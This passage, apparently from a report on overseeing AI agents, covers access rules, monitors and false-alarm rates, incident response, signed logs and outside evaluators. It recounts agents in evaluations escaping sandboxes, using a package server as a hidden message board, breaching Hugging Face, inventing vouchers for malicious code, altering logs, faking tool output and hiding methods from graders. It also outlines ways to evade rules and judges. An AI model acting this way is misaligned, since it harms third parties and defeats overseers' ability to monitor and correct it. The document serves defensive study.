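A hijacked agent controls the content of its requests, but it gains little by falsifying the recipient, because the mail server delivers the email to whatever address the request contains. If the agent puts in a colleague's address to get past the rule, the colleague receives the email. The company's list of contacts is a better target. If the agent can add contacts, it can make an unknown address a known one and then write to it. An agent should therefore not be able to edit the records that its own rules depend on.

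A patient attacker can evade rules based on normal behaviour by staying below the level that triggers an alert. NIST describes a personnel employee who usually opens 20 to 30 records a day, and a system that raises an alert above 100. An attacker with that employee's login could take 90 a day and have 4,000 records in 45 days. Such rules are harder to apply to agents because their normal workload varies so much. The report agent may open no customer records for two months and then thousands at the end of the quarter.

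An agent's stated purpose is weak evidence if the model writes it. A hijacked model can describe a leak as "sending the quarterly report to the auditor", so the description doesn't help a gateway detect the leak. In Stevens's design, the backend takes the task from the place where the employee started, such as a page for replying to a ticket. Web pages that the agent reads later can't change this record, so it is good evidence of what the employee chose, but it isn't evidence that the agent is doing that task. The model's own statement can expose an honest misunderstanding, as when an agent told to "clean up my folders" writes that it will delete them, but it doesn't protect against deception.

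Even when the facts are accurate, it is harder to decide whether the data is appropriate for a particular use. TechRadar's *AI security is not enough*, an opinion piece by a marketing director at the data company Denodo, notes that a fraud investigator's agent and a lending agent may both have legitimate access to a customer's account information. Information used to detect fraud may not be suitable for deciding which products to offer someone. A context-aware system can address part of this problem by tying access to the task, so that a lending run cannot open the fraud file.

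Context-aware access cannot help when a task needs the data for one step but must ignore it in another. A lending agent may need an applicant's date of birth to confirm her identity, while company policy forbids it to consider her age in the loan decision. The access system would record a legitimate read and, later, a refused loan. To find out whether age affected the result, somebody would have to rerun the loan decision with a different date of birth and compare the outcomes. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce information-flow policies for the same reason. A contextual access decision can therefore show that the agent was allowed to read the data for this task, but not that it used the data appropriately.

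### Rules or a model that judges intent

The four-line email rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts, but no such rule can interpret "clean up my folders". Another language model could check whether the proposed action matches the user's request. It might flag deletion as a strange way to tidy up, even without a rule about folders.

The judge can also be wrong, and its verdict may vary between runs. NIST warned in 2020 that attackers might trick software agents that help administer access controls into granting the attackers more access. If the judge reads the same malicious page as the report agent, the same instruction may mislead both. A company can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the director's request and the proposed action, although an attacker may have influenced the text of the email too. Using the same model for both jobs would increase the risk, because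 two instances of one model often failed together in the trials by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

A sensible compromise is to let the judge make a verdict stricter but never looser. For example, it could hold an email that the rules allow, but not release one they forbid. An attacker who fooled the judge would gain only what the written rules already permitted. Mistaken suspicions would cause delays, because each would send another question to a person.

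### When human approval helps

Asking a person helps when she knows something the system doesn't. If the unknown address belongs to an auditor hired yesterday, the director can say so, even if the auditor isn't in the contact list yet. But she can judge the request only if she sees what will happen. The approval screen should therefore show the recipient and attachment from the email itself rather than a summary from the model, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring one. The approval should apply only to that exact email.

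Frequent requests undermine this. NIST's August post compares them to an attack on two-factor login in which an intruder sends prompts until the victim accepts one. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow" to keep the work moving. Suppose the director receives 40 requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. On average, she will meet a harmful one every 25 working days, after approving about a thousand others. If she approves it by reflex, the log will show that she authorised the leak. NIST warns that thoughtless approvals weaken the accountability they are supposed to provide.

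Stevens adds a fresh login before an approval. This makes it more likely that the director herself approved the request, but not that she read it. Logging in again 40 times a day would be unbearable, so this check suits rare decisions with serious consequences.

NIST points to approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests, though it gives no measurements of how well they work. The director could approve a plan that lets the agent read third-quarter revenue by customer, visit five competitors' websites and send one email to three finance colleagues before 18:00. The engine would check each step against the plan, and the agent would contact her only if it needed to go beyond the plan.

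Because nobody can list the agent's steps in advance, the plan can leave their order and number open and fix the things that matter most, such as which data the agent may read and where it may send anything. Too tight a plan brings back the requests for approval, while too loose a plan becomes another broad permission. If a model drafts the plan, it should finish before the agent reads any outside material, or an attacker could use that material to add a step for the director to approve.

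A flight plan is a written policy, even if the director approved it only five minutes before the run. To apply it, the engine needs facts from the run, such as the recipient's address and whether the agent has already sent the one email the plan allows. Context-aware access in general applies a written policy to runtime facts, so it can fail if the policy is flawed or if the facts are wrong or missing. The rule that blocked Wednesday's email was sound, but if the database server had failed to log the read, the rule would have let the customer names go to a colleague without clearance.

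## Monitoring: what observed behaviour shows and misses

The four-line email rule covers the leaks its author thought of. A monitor, which is a person or program that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspected violations, can also detect problems that no rule describes. If the report agent began querying the customer database every few seconds all night, each query would be permitted, but a monitor reading the log could flag the pattern as unusual.

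Monitoring depends on the third premise of the case for runtime evidence, that observers can accurately see what a deployed agent does, and see it in time to act. Several incidents in 2026 tested that premise on live systems.

### What a monitor can watch

Suppose the report agent writes a script that reads the customer list and posts it to a website. Four kinds of observation could reveal this:

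| What people watch | What they might see | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent ran a script | What the script did, if the harness records it as one step |
| Network traffic | A large upload to an unfamiliar site | Data that leaves through a service the agent is allowed to use |
| Effects on other systems | Thousands of reads in the database server's log | Changes on systems that the company cannot inspect |
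| The model's written reasoning | A plan to post the list, perhaps before the script runs | Reasons that the model never wrote down |

Most companies already have tools that monitor their networks, machines and logins. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned these tools may not be enough, because they can miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Methods for monitoring agents are less settled. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems, using three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

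A monitor can examine an action before or after it takes effect. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines each tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and either blocks it or asks the user. A monitor that reads logs afterwards doesn't slow the agent down and can compare many agents' paths, but it can't prevent the action. A false alarm holds up legitimate work if it comes before the action, and wastes a reviewer's time if it comes afterwards.

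### Three incidents on live systems

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code.

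On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had only general security monitoring, with nothing built to watch the exercise as it ran. To find the other cases, staff had to go back through the full set of runs, using software and expert reading. They found no resulting real-world harm. They still cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because a record of its actions doesn't show how it interpreted the situation.

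The July intrusion at Hugging Face did more damage, and the first warnings came weeks before it. OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They could run code on isolated machines and fetch software packages through an internal server, but they were not supposed to reach the internet. They took over the package server, got out through it, and used credentials that people had left exposed online to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they hoped to find answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report supplies most of this chronology:

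| Date | What people observed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed, then signs that agents had controlled it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | An intruder in Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off its access on 13 July |
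| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

The date on which Hugging Face cut off access comes from an account by the blogger Philipp Dubach.

The June alert was accurate. Responders saw that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board to share what they had learned, but underestimated what this meant. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered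 an earlier response.

The July alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face while cleaning up. Hugging Face, meanwhile, had caught and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but this evidence did not show who ran the agents. OpenAI had records of its agents but did not know what they had done at Hugging Face. The two companies had to compare the stolen credentials before either could be confident that they were investigating the same incident.

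In the third case, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, which matches the 84-day delay TechRadar reports. So 10 to 40 of those days passed after OpenAI knew, and better detection could not have shortened that part of the delay.

TechRadar lists other slow discoveries. Anthropic reported that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. These delays matter to victims partly because organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim who hears on day 84 has less than a week to save the earliest evidence.

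All three incidents involved agents in training or evaluation, often with safeguards reduced, so they don't show how often an ordinary office agent would behave this way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its original level when it ran with Codex's production harness and system prompt. The incidents are better evidence of the limits of observers, since even organisations that specialise in testing dangerous behaviour took days or weeks to understand what their own agents were doing.

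### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and ten are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

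9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

On average, a reviewer will go through more than a hundred alarms for each real one. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 84 hours a day, or the full working day of ten or eleven people. Reviewers will be tempted to dismiss alarms by reflex, as the sales director was when she had 40 approvals a day.

Catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would barely help, because reviewers would still face 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more. Reviewers would then see about 100 false alarms alongside the nine true ones, so one alarm in twelve would be real.

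A second check can achieve something similar. Suppose another reviewer, human or machine, examines all 1,009 alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones but only 5% of the false ones. That leaves about eight true alarms and 50 false ones, so roughly one in seven is real. But the company now misses an average of 1.9 harmful actions a day instead of one. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first, which is a reason to use a different model for it.

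Severity tiers sort alarms by how much harm the action could do, not by how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose 20 of the false alarms and six of the true ones involve data leaving the company or a change to its security settings. If only those 26 wake somebody up, nearly one in four of those calls is for a true alarm. The other 983 alarms, including three true ones, wait until morning. This is reasonable if those three can do little harm overnight, so the system depends on putting alarms in the right tier. In June, OpenAI's responders effectively put the message board in the wrong tier.

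OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the runs continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop them. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. Pausing by default makes sense for severe alerts, but doing so for all 1,009 alarms would keep a company's agents paused for much of the day.

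A company can also monitor more closely where misbehaviour is more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to take part. AISI similarly found that some of its misbehaving agents had received faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, although others had received correct instructions.

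If harmful actions were concentrated to the same degree, a company that monitored only the 22% of actions on such tasks would get about eight true alarms and 220 false ones a day. Compared with monitoring every action, it would lose less than one true alarm a day and avoid nearly 800 false ones. For the report agent, an obvious warning sign would be a run that keeps failing to find a competitor's prices but doesn't stop.

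### How accurate monitors are

Published results often omit one of the numbers in this calculation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to detect whether a coding agent was cheating on its tests. For the kinds of cheating they measured, the monitor caught 95% when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. A company can't work out how many reviewers it would need from a detection rate alone.

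*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an ordinary task along with a hidden harmful one, and asked other models to pick out the harmful runs. The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Given one harmful run and one harmless run, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. But a company that can tolerate flagging only one harmless run in a thousand needs to know how many harmful runs the monitor would still catch at that limit, which this score doesn't determine.

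In Wang and colleagues' test of AgentSpec, which consisted of risky requests, about one in six alarms was false, a rate that would be manageable for reviewers. In ordinary use, almost every action is harmless, so the same rules would produce many more false alarms for each true one. When a vendor says that most of its monitor's alarms are real, a buyer should ask how common violations were in the test.

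OpenAI later tested its newer monitors on the Hugging Face incident. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either monitor. A monitor that flagged every action would have passed the same test. A page would have prevented the breach only if its recipients had stopped the runs, which the recipients of the June alert did not do.

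### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. It can reveal a plan in time to stop it, and can distinguish a mistake from an attempt to cheat when the actions look the same. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide from automated graders how they had obtained an answer, and their reasoning described these attempts very explicitly.

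Nobody caught this in time because OpenAI had mainly monitored reasoning in its staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs. When it later reviewed millions of past runs, it found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during part of the training that produced the model that drove the intrusion. This evidence had existed for some time before anyone searched it. OpenAI now aims to monitor reasoning in all work where a model has tools.

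OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra indicates that written reasoning has become a less dependable signal of what a model is doing.

An agent's written reasoning can justify blocking an action even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its decision. If the report agent writes that it will send the customer list to a stranger, the company should stop it. But innocent-looking reasoning is a poor reason to approve an action, as is an agent's own statement of its purpose.

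### What the US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to the National Law Review's summary, a "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving strangers, but the definition could still cover their attempts to deceive them. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

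By this definition, OpenAI had a control incident in June when its agents took over the package server, more than two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. A shared definition might have made it harder to treat that takeover as a routine technical problem.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker instructs, including through prompt injection, which TechRadar criticises as a blind spot. It counts a control incident if the report agent leaks the customer list unprompted, but not if a malicious web page makes it do so. This distinction is useful for working out what to fix but less useful for deciding what to flag, because the monitor detects the same email in both cases and the cause may not be known until somebody investigates.

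For detection, the agencies advise operators to define each agent's intended scope and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions. Agents should not be able to interfere with the monitors or their logs. Operators should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that text from an agent may contain an attack on the model that reads it.

The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent goes where it should not. A company could put a fake password in a folder that the report agent has no reason to open, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. Canaries largely avoid the base-rate problem because legitimate work almost never touches them. But they catch only agents that touch them, and an agent that leaks real customer records through its ordinary tools may never do so.

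To contain an incident, operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. They should then rebuild compromised systems and look for back doors and hidden channels between agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages as well as for bad behaviour. Such a policy would help with failures like Aurite AI's, where a component verified nothing for fifty days, but only if operators had a way to detect the outage other than the component's own status report.

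Participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that stopping one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services. In the first hours of OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July, for example, responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Before restarting, operators should confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. These checks would not have been enough in July. OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take over the package server, but after the restart the agents found another and were back on the internet by 8 July. A replay only tests whether the old attack still works, so operators also need to consider why the agents were looking for a way out and whether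 they still have a reason to.

A company that buys its report agent from a vendor can follow some of this advice too, by planting canaries in its own systems and revoking the agent's credentials if something goes wrong.

### When detection comes too late

Detection can't undo an irreversible act, such as a leak of the customer list. Agents also move quickly. At Hugging Face, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets after the alert and before responders began stopping the runs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can react. Even in AISI's case, where people reacted quickly, a maintainer whose approval the agent needed stopped the most serious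 attempt.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that people can't write a rule against something they haven't imagined. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package server to fetch software. The agents also used it to leave each other notes, without having to break in. Nobody had forbidden this, because nobody had thought of a package server as a place to talk. OpenAI could remove the shared login only after people had seen how agents were using it. Testing before deployment can also expose unforeseen behaviour, but only if someone observes the test.

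The objection is strongest when a single step causes the harm. One email can leak the customer list without warning, so the company needs a control that acts before the email is sent. The objection is weaker when an agent must take many steps to cause serious harm, because the early steps may be detectable and still reversible. For example, the June alert came two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the runs then, and kept them stopped until it understood the message board, it might well have prevented the intrusion.

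A company can also delay an action to give a monitor time to check it. The mail server could hold the report agent's outside emails for ten minutes and cancel any that the monitor flags. The cancellation would have to be automatic, since a person asleep at 03:00 is unlikely to respond in time. False alarms would therefore sometimes block legitimate emails. For an agent that sends one report a quarter, the delay and an occasional blocked email would matter little. An agent that answers customers all day would need a much lower false-alarm rate, and its customers might not want to wait ten minutes for a reply.

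## Records that an outsider can check

Suppose customer names from the quarterly report turn up at a competitor, and the affected customers hire an auditor. The company insists that its agent emailed nobody outside the firm, and it produces a log as proof. The auditor has little reason to believe the log, because the company wrote it, stored it and chose what to show her. Oswal and Cadeddu consider such logs adequate for debugging but not for a dispute, where the reader doubts the party that kept them.

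To count as evidence for the auditor, the log needs four properties:

- Authentic: it comes from the component it names as its author.
- Unaltered: nobody has changed an entry since.
- Complete: no relevant action is missing.
- True: the entries describe what actually happened.

Cryptography can establish who wrote a record and expose later changes to it. It does much less for completeness and almost nothing for truth.

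### A log with four entries

A hash function gives a text a different fingerprint if even one character changes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose the log of the report agent's run has four entries, and someone later edits the second to hide an outside email. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

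| Entry | Action | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read revenue by customer | 4b1e | 4b1e |
| 2 | Email an outside address (edited to a colleague's) | 90c7 | d25a |
| 3 | Save the report | 3fa8 | 17e3 |
| 4 | Email the finance department | c61d | 8b90 |

The edit changes the fingerprint of entry 2. Entry 3's original fingerprint depended on entry 2's old one, 90c7, so it no longer matches, and neither does entry 4's. A forger could recalculate all three, as in the last column, and produce a consistent chain. To prevent this, the logging software signs each fingerprint with a private key that the forger doesn't have.

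But the company controls the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose system keeps a log of this kind, admit that an operator with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the log and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier copy would notice. The auditor should therefore receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every night. If she has c61d, she will notice if the company later shows her a chain that ends in 8b90 instead.

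Her copy also protects against a simpler trick, deleting the last entry. If the company deletes entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain, and only someone who knows that the log once ended in c61d can tell that an entry is missing. Oswal and Cadeddu hold that an exported log must include the period it covers and whether it is complete, and that software must mark the log as incomplete if it can't determine this. An earlier version of their system got this wrong.

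Fingerprints can't reveal an action that never passed through the logging point. If the agent ran a script that posted the customer list straight to a website, the log would still have four entries, valid signatures and no gap. The company has to close every route around the logging point, or the auditor has to compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as the firewall's.

### Who should write the log

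The enforcement point, rather than the agent, should write the log, because a hijacked agent could omit an email or misdescribe it. A gateway in front of the mail server handles every message sent through that server, whatever the agent reports.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to change the records of their own conduct, and they modified some logs within their reach (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But the transcripts that people later read came from a different source, which the investigators did not see the agents alter. This is good evidence for keeping a log where the agent can't reach it.

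A protected log isn't sufficient, though, because it can preserve false information. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool output that agents had deliberately produced, all of it in small, easily noticed tests. The gateway should therefore record the recipient and attachment of the email it handled, not the agent's description of them.

Signing also takes time. Each entry depends on the one before, so requests that arrive together have to queue. A company can avoid the queue by letting an action proceed once its entry is safely stored and signing the entry moments later, but somebody could alter the entry before it is signed. Oswal and Cadeddu say a company should treat the choice to delay signing as a security decision, even though the reason for it is speed.

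### Proving which software ran

The auditor still doesn't know whether the gateway ran the rules that the company showed her. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to someone elsewhere what software it is running. In the IETF's 2023 architecture for Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS), an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. Here the attester is the gateway's machine, the verifier is a service that the company doesn't run, and the relying party is the auditor.

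The evidence has to come from something the company can't easily forge, which is why these systems use trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area that a processor creates for a program, isolating the program's memory from the rest of the machine and even from its administrator. A typical check goes like this:

1. When the gateway starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and configuration it loads. This is the measurement.
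2. The verifier sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the public half of the gateway's log-signing key. Its own signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with that of the version that reviewers approved.
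5. The auditor receives the result and decides whether to accept log entries signed with the gateway's key.

The random number stops the company from replaying an old statement. If the approved code never releases the log-signing key, the company also can't re-sign an edited log on another machine. SPIRE runs related checks before it issues an identity, but they are often weaker because they can rely on the operating system instead of the chip.

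The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. A malicious web page that the agent reads later doesn't change it, so the measurement is the same whether or not the agent has been hijacked. A match shows that the approved version ran, but that version may have bugs or make poor decisions, such as sending an email it shouldn't.

Attestation could reveal Tuesday's change of model if the measured configuration included the model's files. When the model is rented, the processor measures only the harness, so attestation can't reveal the change unless the supplier offers it too.

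### Proofs attached to single actions

Some designs go further and attach evidence to each action, which a gate checks before allowing it. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) builds on a scheme called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. An approver examines one exact action and signs a short-lived pass for it. Just before the action, trusted software reconstructs the final request, and the gate compares it with the pass. If they match, the gate marks the pass as used and writes a receipt in the same database transaction. For the report agent, the pass could cover one email with one recipient and one attachment. If a web page then caused the model to change the recipient, the gate would block the email.

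"Proof" is a generous word for this. The signature proves that the approver accepted the action, not that the action is safe.

Wang measured 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's cloud. With 32 workers running at once, 95% of final checks took less than 10 milliseconds when the pass was ready in advance, compared with 334 milliseconds when the worker had to request approval at that point. But preparing passes in advance raised the mean time for the whole process, including preparation and waiting, from about half a second to two seconds. It therefore helps when someone knows the action well before it is due, such as sending a finished report at nine the next morning, but not when an agent has to send an email as soon as it has written it.

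*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) puts enforcement inside trusted hardware. The design turns a policy into a grammar of permitted actions and, as the model writes, blocks any word fragment that would break the grammar. A remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, so the system performs only one per period, such as every 60 seconds, and compares policy fingerprints locally in between. At 100 actions a minute, attestation would add an average of about 2 milliseconds per action. If the network fails for longer than the period, the agent halts.

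| Design | What an outsider can check | Cost | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu's signed log | The sequence of policy decisions | Not measured; a network round trip and a database write for each action, plus a helper program beside each agent | Every action passes the gateway, and someone outside has an earlier copy |
| Wang's passes | An approver accepted this exact action, and the gate released it once | About 10 to 11 ms for 95% of final checks with a prepared pass; a longer total time | The approval was sound, its facts are still current, and all gates share one list of used passes |
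| Sharma's hardware enforcement | Approved software applied the current policy | At least 200 ms per attestation; the target of under 1 ms per check is untested | The grammar captures the policy, and the hardware is secure |

None of the three proves that an action had its intended effect. A receipt from Wang's gate shows that the gate allowed a request, but the program might have crashed before sending it. Wang therefore retrieved the uploaded files separately and compared them with the approved content. Sharma's evidence for safety comes from software that explored 324 distinct states of a simplified model. It found no violations, but this provides little evidence about faults that the model leaves out.

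### What verified execution is worth

Aaraj argues that these tools together can prove that a particular version of an agent ran in an approved environment, used only authorised data and enforced the required policies before acting. The claim about the version is the best supported, because a measurement tests it directly. The claim about data depends on a complete log, so it fails if the agent had any route to data that the logging point didn't cover.

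Even a flawless proof establishes only that the system applied the stated rules. Suppose the company mistakenly labelled its customer records as unrestricted. The attested gateway would check the label, let the customer list go to a stranger and sign an accurate entry recording that the email complied with policy. Sharma likewise acknowledges that a harmful action that fits the grammar goes ahead and receives a clean signed record. In Sharma's example application, chemotherapy dosing for children, a permitted dose could still be wrong for the child.

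The proof would still help a court decide who should pay, because the auditor could use it to establish that the leak happened, that the approved software was running and that the company's own label caused the failure. But it would give the customers no reason to trust the next run until somebody had corrected the label. Verified execution can therefore support trust only when the person relying on it has also seen the rules and thinks they are good.

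Aaraj argues that no vendor should have sole authority over verification, and Oswal and Cadeddu publish a checking tool that customers can run without the vendor's systems. Records may also have to outlast the cryptography that protects them. Aaraj recommends designing systems so that companies can replace their cryptographic algorithms, partly because of the threat from quantum computers.

### What detailed records give away

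A log detailed enough to settle the dispute would contain the leaked email, and with it a second copy of the customer list, which anyone who audited the agent could read.

For actions that nobody has yet defined, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of the parameters but never their values, and the database has no column for values. The log would show that an agent tried an unknown action with a field called "recipient", but not who the recipient was. This protects privacy but leaves out the facts that the auditor most needs. Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that data can leak to the policy engine, which needs some of an action's details to evaluate it. An administrator can expose another field to the engine without triggering any refusal or warning.

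A compromise is to put only a fingerprint of the email in the log and store the email elsewhere. In a dispute, the company hands over the email and the auditor checks that it matches the fingerprint. If privacy law requires the company to delete the email, it can do so without breaking the chain, though nobody can then examine what the email contained. The software should add a secret random value before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise somebody could work out a short entry, such as a salary, by trying every likely figure until one matched.

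### Six days at OpenAI

Fingerprints don't show why agents misbehaved, so somebody has to read what the agents wrote. At an AI developer, those records also contain trade secrets. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and to Greenblatt, who works at the research nonprofit Redwood Research. Their full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), discloses more than usual about the terms of that access.

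OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI arranged the last visit because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and it supplied a fuller set. Some activity was still missing, and the investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

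The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. However, the investigators could disclose whether redactions had affected their conclusions, and they reported no important redactions beyond those they described. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging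 companies from inviting outsiders influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

Still, without this access, outsiders could not have learned why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards have since become adequate, because the investigators were not allowed to examine them.

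### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers. But *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

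Anthropic came closer to keeping its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

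Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with the company, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such commercial ties.

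The first result of METR's access shows how much confidentiality can limit what outsiders can check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check the reasoning themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

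OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

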